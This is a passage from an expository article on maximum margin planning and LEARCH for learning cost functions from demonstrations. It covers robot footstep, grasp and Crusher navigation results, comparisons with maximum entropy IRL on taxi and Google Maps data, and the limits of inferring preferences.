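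With blurred greyscale features, chosen to make the difference between the methods clear, the linear method again learned little more than to take the shortest route. The log-linear version of LEARCH reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour within 6 rounds, and within 20 it reached a much lower objective value than the linear method did in 300. It also had a lower validation loss than the linear method when both used a stronger set of features that included colour classes and texture.

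These gains came with weaker theoretical guarantees. The objective is convex in the costs but not in the weights inside the exponential, so the 2006 convergence theorem does not apply. Ratliff and colleagues proved only that a small enough step lowers the objective if the learner can follow the functional gradient exactly. In practice the regression only approximates that gradient, and they left open the question of when the method should be expected to do well.

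### Footsteps and grasps

Planning each footstep of a legged robot is slow because the planner must consider a very large number of positions. Ratliff and colleagues used MMPBoost to train a fast two-dimensional planner to reproduce the body paths that a footstep planner had found, which served as the demonstrations. They then used the fast planner's cost estimates to guide the footstep planner's search.

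For a two-legged robot with common settings, the learned guide cut the number of positions searched by an average factor of about 11, compared with either straight-line distance or a hand-made cost map. The plans were somewhat worse, by a cost roughly equal to ten extra footsteps compared with straight-line guidance and two to three compared with the hand-made map. For the four-legged LittleDog, the average speedups were 2.2 and 3.5.

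LEARCH also learned to choose footsteps directly. Ratliff and colleagues steered LittleDog across rough ground by remote control and trained small neural networks to score 961 possible positions for the next footstep. The features described the terrain under the foot, how far the robot would stretch, and how stable it would be afterwards. The learner learned the operator's preference for cracks that gave a firm foothold, and on flat ground it chose steps the robot could comfortably make.

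A similar experiment used 23 demonstrated grasps of simulated objects by a three-fingered hand. The learner chose among 2,496 combinations of hand rotation, finger spread and distance, and its grasps of unseen objects usually resembled the demonstrator's. In both tasks, planning meant comparing every option on a list. The results are mostly pictures, with no count of how often the robot stumbled or dropped something.

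### Crusher

The most extensive trials used Crusher, the six-wheeled vehicle whose cost functions had needed extensive hand tuning. David Silver led the work at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center. In *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, Silver and Bagnell describe the work as an independent implementation, although Bagnell had helped develop the original method.

The task was to turn satellite images and aerial laser scans into a cost map before the robot set out. A person drew example routes on an image, and LEARCH learned costs from them, with two adjustments for imprecise drawing. The team could reuse the same drawings with any subset of the data. Purely nonlinear regressions tended to overfit. A mostly linear function with a few small decision trees worked best. Ratliff and colleagues noted that this form resembles the functions engineers had been writing by hand.

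On a site of about 60 square kilometres, they compared a learned map with an engineered one, using routes from a team member who had not worked directly on either kind of map. The average loss was 0.551 for the learned map and 0.675 for the engineered one. Crusher then drove two courses at different sites, several months apart. Only the overhead map changed between runs, and Crusher's onboard perception system scored the ground it crossed.

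| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but faster, and its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. On the second course, the engineered map led it over worse ground than it met with no map. Total cost is a better test than agreement with drawn routes, because it comes from a separate system with much more detailed data. But engineers set that system's costs, and two courses with one result per map give little evidence of how much the outcome varies between runs.

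Sources give different totals for the distance driven. The proceedings abstract of *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) gives over 150 kilometres, while Carnegie Mellon's page for the paper gives over 300. By 2009, according to Ratliff and colleagues, Crusher had used LEARCH maps for more than 600 kilometres of driving monitored by the project's sponsor, plus hundreds more in other tests. LEARCH had become the default way of making Crusher's overhead maps in 2007. The distances show that the method was dependable enough for regular use, but they don't measure its contribution, because Crusher could also drive on its onboard sensors alone. *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) extended the approach to those sensors.

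### Training other structured predictors

The training procedure requires only a fast way to find the best loss-augmented answer, so it can be used for problems other than route planning. In 2007 Ratliff and colleagues tested it on the handwritten words that Taskar, Guestrin and Koller had used in 2003. They split the data into ten parts and trained on 600 words at a time, testing on the other 5,500. The average error was 0.20, statistically equivalent to the earlier result, and all ten runs took 17 seconds in total. Training on 5,500 words and testing on 600 lowered the error to 0.13.

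The handwriting experiments also tested whether varying the margin helped. With no margin, as in the perceptron, the learner quickly overfitted. A fixed margin did better, and a margin that grew with the number of wrong letters gave the lowest test error.

A second test labelled points in laser scans as ground, shrubs, trees or buildings. Earlier researchers had solved the quadratic program with CPLEX, a commercial solver. It needed so much memory that they could use only about 30,000 of the 20 million points. On the same reduced set, the subgradient method passed CPLEX's best objective value after about 65 minutes, roughly the time reported for CPLEX. A variant that also used curvature information took about 15 minutes. The subgradient method's memory use grows in proportion to the number of training points, so it could handle far larger sets.

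Ratliff and colleagues credited earlier work by Yann LeCun and others, who in 1998 had trained handwriting recognisers by gradient descent through the step that picks the best reading. Maximum margin planning added the loss-scaled margin, which made the objective convex. The extragradient method of Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan applied to fewer problems, since it worked only where a linear program could find the best answer.

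Other researchers adopted the subgradient method within a few years. In 2009 Ratliff and colleagues cited work by Daniel Munoz and colleagues on labelling laser scans, and work by Alex Kulesza and Fernando Pereira on training when exact prediction is too slow. By 2011 *Learning efficiently with approximate inference via dual losses*, which also addresses slow prediction, had listed subgradient methods, cutting-plane methods and the perceptron as existing ways to train structured predictors.

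## Imperfect demonstrators and later methods, 2008 to 2026

Maximum margin planning does not model how demonstrators make errors or assign a probability to each route they might take. People wander, misjudge distances and choose differently from one day to the next, so a program cannot treat their routes as facts, as it can the correct readings of handwritten words. The method's slack variables measure how badly a demonstration fits the learned costs, but they cannot show whether the demonstrator made a mistake or cared about something the features leave out.

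### Demonstrations that no cost function explains

In 2009 Ratliff and colleagues discussed "unachievable" examples, which are demonstrated paths that no available cost function makes optimal. One such path swings widely around some obstacles on uniform ground. Every cell has the same features and so the same cost, which means a shorter path closer to the obstacles always has a lower total cost. The researchers found a slight form of this fault in a high percentage of human demonstrations, because people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary.

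The road-and-grass example shows how an imperfect demonstration can distort the learned costs. Training on the first map, where the demonstrator used 4 road cells instead of 2 grass cells, ended with costs of 0.2 for road and 1.4 for grass. Suppose a second map is all grass, and the demonstrator takes a route of 3 cells when a separate route crosses only 2. The planner returns the shorter route for any positive grass cost. The subgradient for this map is therefore always (0, 3) − (0, 2) = (0, 1), and with a step size of 0.1, each update from it lowers the cost of grass by 0.1. The first update brings it down to 1.3, and the road route on the first map no longer beats the grass route by the full margin.

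The first map then has the opposite effect, so the result depends on the number of demonstrations of each kind. Suppose every cell must cost at least 0.1 and the regulariser is off. With one wandering demonstration, the total violation is smallest at 0.1 for road and 1.2 for grass, and the planner still takes the road. With three, both costs fall to 0.1. The road on the first map then costs 0.4 and the shortcut 0.2, so the planner drives across the grass. A single demonstration that crosses 103 grass cells when 100 would be enough has as much effect as those three, unless training reduces the weight of long paths, as the 2006 experiments did.

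### Normalised counts and corridors

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz proposed a correction in 2008, and Ratliff and colleagues analysed a version of it the next year. The learner divides the planner's counts by their total and the demonstrator's counts by theirs before comparing them. On the all-grass map, (0, 2) and (0, 3) both become (0, 1), so there is no difference and the cost of grass stays the same. On the first map, the counts become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the update still lowers the cost of road and raises the cost of grass.

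Ratliff and colleagues proved that, for a version that divides by vector length instead of the total, the new update has a positive inner product with the old one unless the two sets of counts are proportional. The two updates therefore point in broadly the same direction. But the new one is not a subgradient of the margin objective, so the 2006 convergence theorem does not cover it.

Their other remedy treats the demonstration as only approximately right. In each round, the planner finds the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around the demonstrated one, and this path becomes the learner's target. If the 2-cell route lies inside the corridor, it becomes the target and the violation disappears. Corridors also help with the opposite error, in which people sometimes pass too close to obstacles in tight spaces, wrongly implying that obstacles have a low cost. An engineer can make the corridor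 narrow where the exact path matters and wide elsewhere, or use two corridors if the demonstrator considers two routes equally good.

The corridor can make the training objective non-convex. The original objective is convex because the demonstrated path's cost is linear in the weights. The corridor replaces that linear cost with a second minimum, and the difference between two minima need not be convex, so training can stop at a poor local minimum. Ratliff and colleagues conceded that this could happen with a single path, but they found the local minima "quite satisfactory" with more than a few examples. The corridor also adds a setting, its width, which they suggest choosing by performance on validation paths.

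Neither remedy identifies why the demonstrator deviated. A driver who stays three metres from a wall may be careless about distance or may want the clearance. If no feature records the distance to the wall, the data are the same in either case, and both remedies treat the deviation as noise.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi test

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the demonstrated path be optimal. They, including Bagnell, who had co-invented the margin method, argued that it has significant drawbacks when no single cost function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They thought this happens often, either because the demonstrator errs or because the planner's model leaves out part of the situation.

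Their method gives every path y a probability:

P(y) = exp(−w·f(y)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(−w·f(y)) over all paths. Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7. The formula follows from a rule for choosing among the many distributions that match the demonstrator's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the matching requires. This settles the ambiguity that Abbeel and Ng had left open when they allowed any mixture with the right counts.

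Training looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The gradient of the negative log-probability, averaged over the demonstrations, is

(demonstrator's average feature counts) − Σ P(y) f(y).

This resembles the subgradient in maximum margin planning, but it uses an average over all paths instead of the single loss-augmented path. The two sets of counts match at the optimum, which restores Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. The objective is convex if actions always have their intended results.

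When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 model is only an approximation. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) that it introduces a bias because it treats the environment's randomness as part of what the demonstrator is optimising. Ziebart corrected this in 2010 by making each action depend only on what has already happened.

The all-grass map shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose many people cross it and some take the 3-cell route. The maximum entropy model gives that route a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)) and sets g so that this equals the share of people who take it. In the margin objective, each person who takes the short route adds a violation of 3 − g until g reaches 3, and each person who takes the long route adds g + 2. The total is smallest at g = 3 as long as fewer than half take the long route.

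| Share taking the longer route | Grass cost, maximum entropy | Grass cost, margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 3 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 3 |
| 49% | 0.04 | 3 |
| 60% | −0.41 | 0.1 (the minimum allowed) |

The margin method in effect takes a majority vote, and the resulting cost of 3 is the number of cells by which the longer route departs from the shorter one. Maximum entropy uses how often the errors occur. It does no better when most people wander, because only a negative cost would then fit.

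Ziebart and colleagues tested the methods on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After removing short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each method had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

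| Method | Route distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn probabilities | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The turn-by-turn method, used in Bayesian IRL, assigns probabilities to the choices at each junction instead of to whole routes. If three routes have equal costs and two of them share the first turn, it gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, while maximum entropy gives all three the same probability.

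Maximum entropy's lead was statistically significant. It improved on the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for maximum margin planning. The comparison favours a probabilistic method because 25 drivers with different habits cannot all be minimising the same costs. The maximum entropy model also considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes during training, which made it faster and limited the number of loops.

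### The Google Maps comparison

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a far larger test, with 110 million training trips and 10 million validation trips from users of the navigation service. The Google team compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, counting a predicted route as correct only if it matched the driven one exactly. The margin method they tested was the LEARCH variant. The results for driving were as follows.

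| Cost function | Margin | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.44% | 45.21% |
| Neural network | 42.41% | 45.44% |
| Separate weight for each road segment | 48.53% | 49.22% |
| Neural network plus segment weights | 46.82% | 50.07% |

All the learned models started from a baseline of predicted travel times with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars, the baseline scored 42.74%, and the linear margin method ended slightly below it. For two-wheelers, the method improved on the baseline, scoring 46.87% against 44.75%.

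With a linear cost function, the margin method trailed by 2.8 points. Giving road segments separate weights raised its score by 6.1 points and cut the deficit to 0.7. Such weights can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closed. But a richer cost function did not always narrow the gap, which was 3.3 points when the team combined segment weights with a neural network.

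The margin method is faster because it runs the planner only once per trip, while maximum entropy must pass over the road network repeatedly to add up the probabilities of all routes. That sum can also become infinite. Longer routes are individually less likely, but there are more of them, and if costs are close to zero, their number grows faster than their probabilities shrink. The team saw this make training unstable and proved that it cannot happen with the margin method.

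The Google team combined the two approaches in receding horizon inverse planning, which uses probabilities for the next H steps and an ordinary planner for the rest of the route. The method reduces to maximum margin planning, with the loss absorbed into the costs, when H = 0, and to maximum entropy when H is unlimited. A horizon of 10 steps gave the best accuracy, 50.30%, which was only slightly higher than that of maximum entropy, but it trained 70% faster. The Google paper describes how maximum margin planning "lost favor" to more stable and accurate probabilistic methods. However, the team intended to answer users' requests by using the learned costs in a fast search for the single lowest-cost route, much as the 2006 method does.

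### Slack variables and the current view of the method

By 2018 the wider field had moved in the same direction. Osa and colleagues, including Bagnell and Abbeel, describe margins as popular in early IRL work and maximum entropy as dominant in later work. They say the margin approach works well when one cost function is clearly better than the alternatives, but suggest that otherwise it may be preferable to learn a distribution over behaviours.

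In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) present tolerance of suboptimal demonstrators as an advantage of maximum margin planning. They point out that Abbeel and Ng's optimisation may return zero weights and a zero margin when the demonstrator is suboptimal, while maximum margin planning with slack variables can still find informative weights.

This is compatible with the 2008 criticism because Gammelli and colleagues compare soft constraints with hard ones, while Ziebart and colleagues compare them with probabilities. Slack guarantees that the optimisation has a solution, but it does not remove the influence of bad demonstrations. On the all-grass map, the wandering path needs slack of g + 2, so the learner can reduce the penalty by lowering the cost of grass. A few small errors among many good demonstrations do little harm, but repeated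 errors in the same direction distort the costs. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is also meant to stop at a zero margin, so a zero margin is a failure only if the aim is to obtain a cost function.

The margin idea is also used in inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research that infers cost functions from observed decisions, such as the delivery routes of experienced drivers. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, start with all the weight vectors that make every observed decision optimal. An earlier proposal was to choose the vector with the smallest worst-case regret, but they show that computing it is intractable in general. They instead choose the vector whose direction is furthest from the boundary of the set, so the decisions stay optimal even if the direction changes somewhat. This requires each alternative to cost more than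 the observed decision by a margin proportional to the difference in their features.

When no weights fit all the data, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues relax this condition into a loss function. In special cases, this loss is equivalent to that of the structured support vector machine, the general form of the objective that Ratliff and colleagues applied to planning in 2006. The training algorithm of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also uses approximate subgradients, for problems with too many possible decisions to list.

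### Whether learned costs reveal values

A cost function can predict routes well without measuring what the traveller cares about. In the all-grass example, the margin method's cost of 3 came from the loss, and its cost of 0.1 came from the minimum set by the engineer. Ratliff and colleagues claimed to be agnostic about whether the demonstrator has a reward function at all, so they did not need these costs to represent the demonstrator's preferences. The Google team expected some of its learned rewards to misrepresent users' preferences, even after considerable effort to filter out poor routes.

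Maximum entropy costs seem easier to interpret, because differences in cost correspond to odds. But they depend on an assumption about how consistently people act on their preferences. If a path's probability is proportional to exp(−β × cost), a small β means a careless person. When a quarter of travellers take the longer grass route, the data determine only that βg = 1.1, where g is the cost of grass. That cost could be 1.1 if travellers are careful (β = 1), or 11 if they are careless (β = 0.1).

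Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) generalized the problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They modelled behaviour as a decision procedure applied to a reward function and asked whether an observer could recover both. Any behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they did, a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite, or someone who follows a fixed rule and wants nothing. These explanations predict the same actions, so more observations cannot distinguish between them. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these degenerate explanations are among the simplest. The observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

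Skalse and Abate studied the standard models of demonstrators, including the optimal and maximum entropy models, and found that even small errors in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Their results concern the reward, so they do not rule out good predictions on maps similar to the training maps. The risk is greater when a robot uses the learned costs in conditions where the demonstrator's errors and preferences would lead to different routes.

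A demonstrator may also deliberately depart from the optimal route to teach. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled learning as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward function, which only the person knows. They showed that the person's best strategy can be to give an informative demonstration instead of an optimal one.

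On the earlier map with three routes, for example, a demonstrator for whom grass costs 2.1 times as much as road would normally take the road, which tells the learner only that the ratio is at least 2. Cutting the corner would cost this demonstrator slightly more, but that route is optimal only when the ratio is exactly 2. A learner designed to treat the path as a lesson could therefore conclude that the true ratio is close to 2. Maximum margin planning, as before, would learn nothing about the cost of grass from that path.
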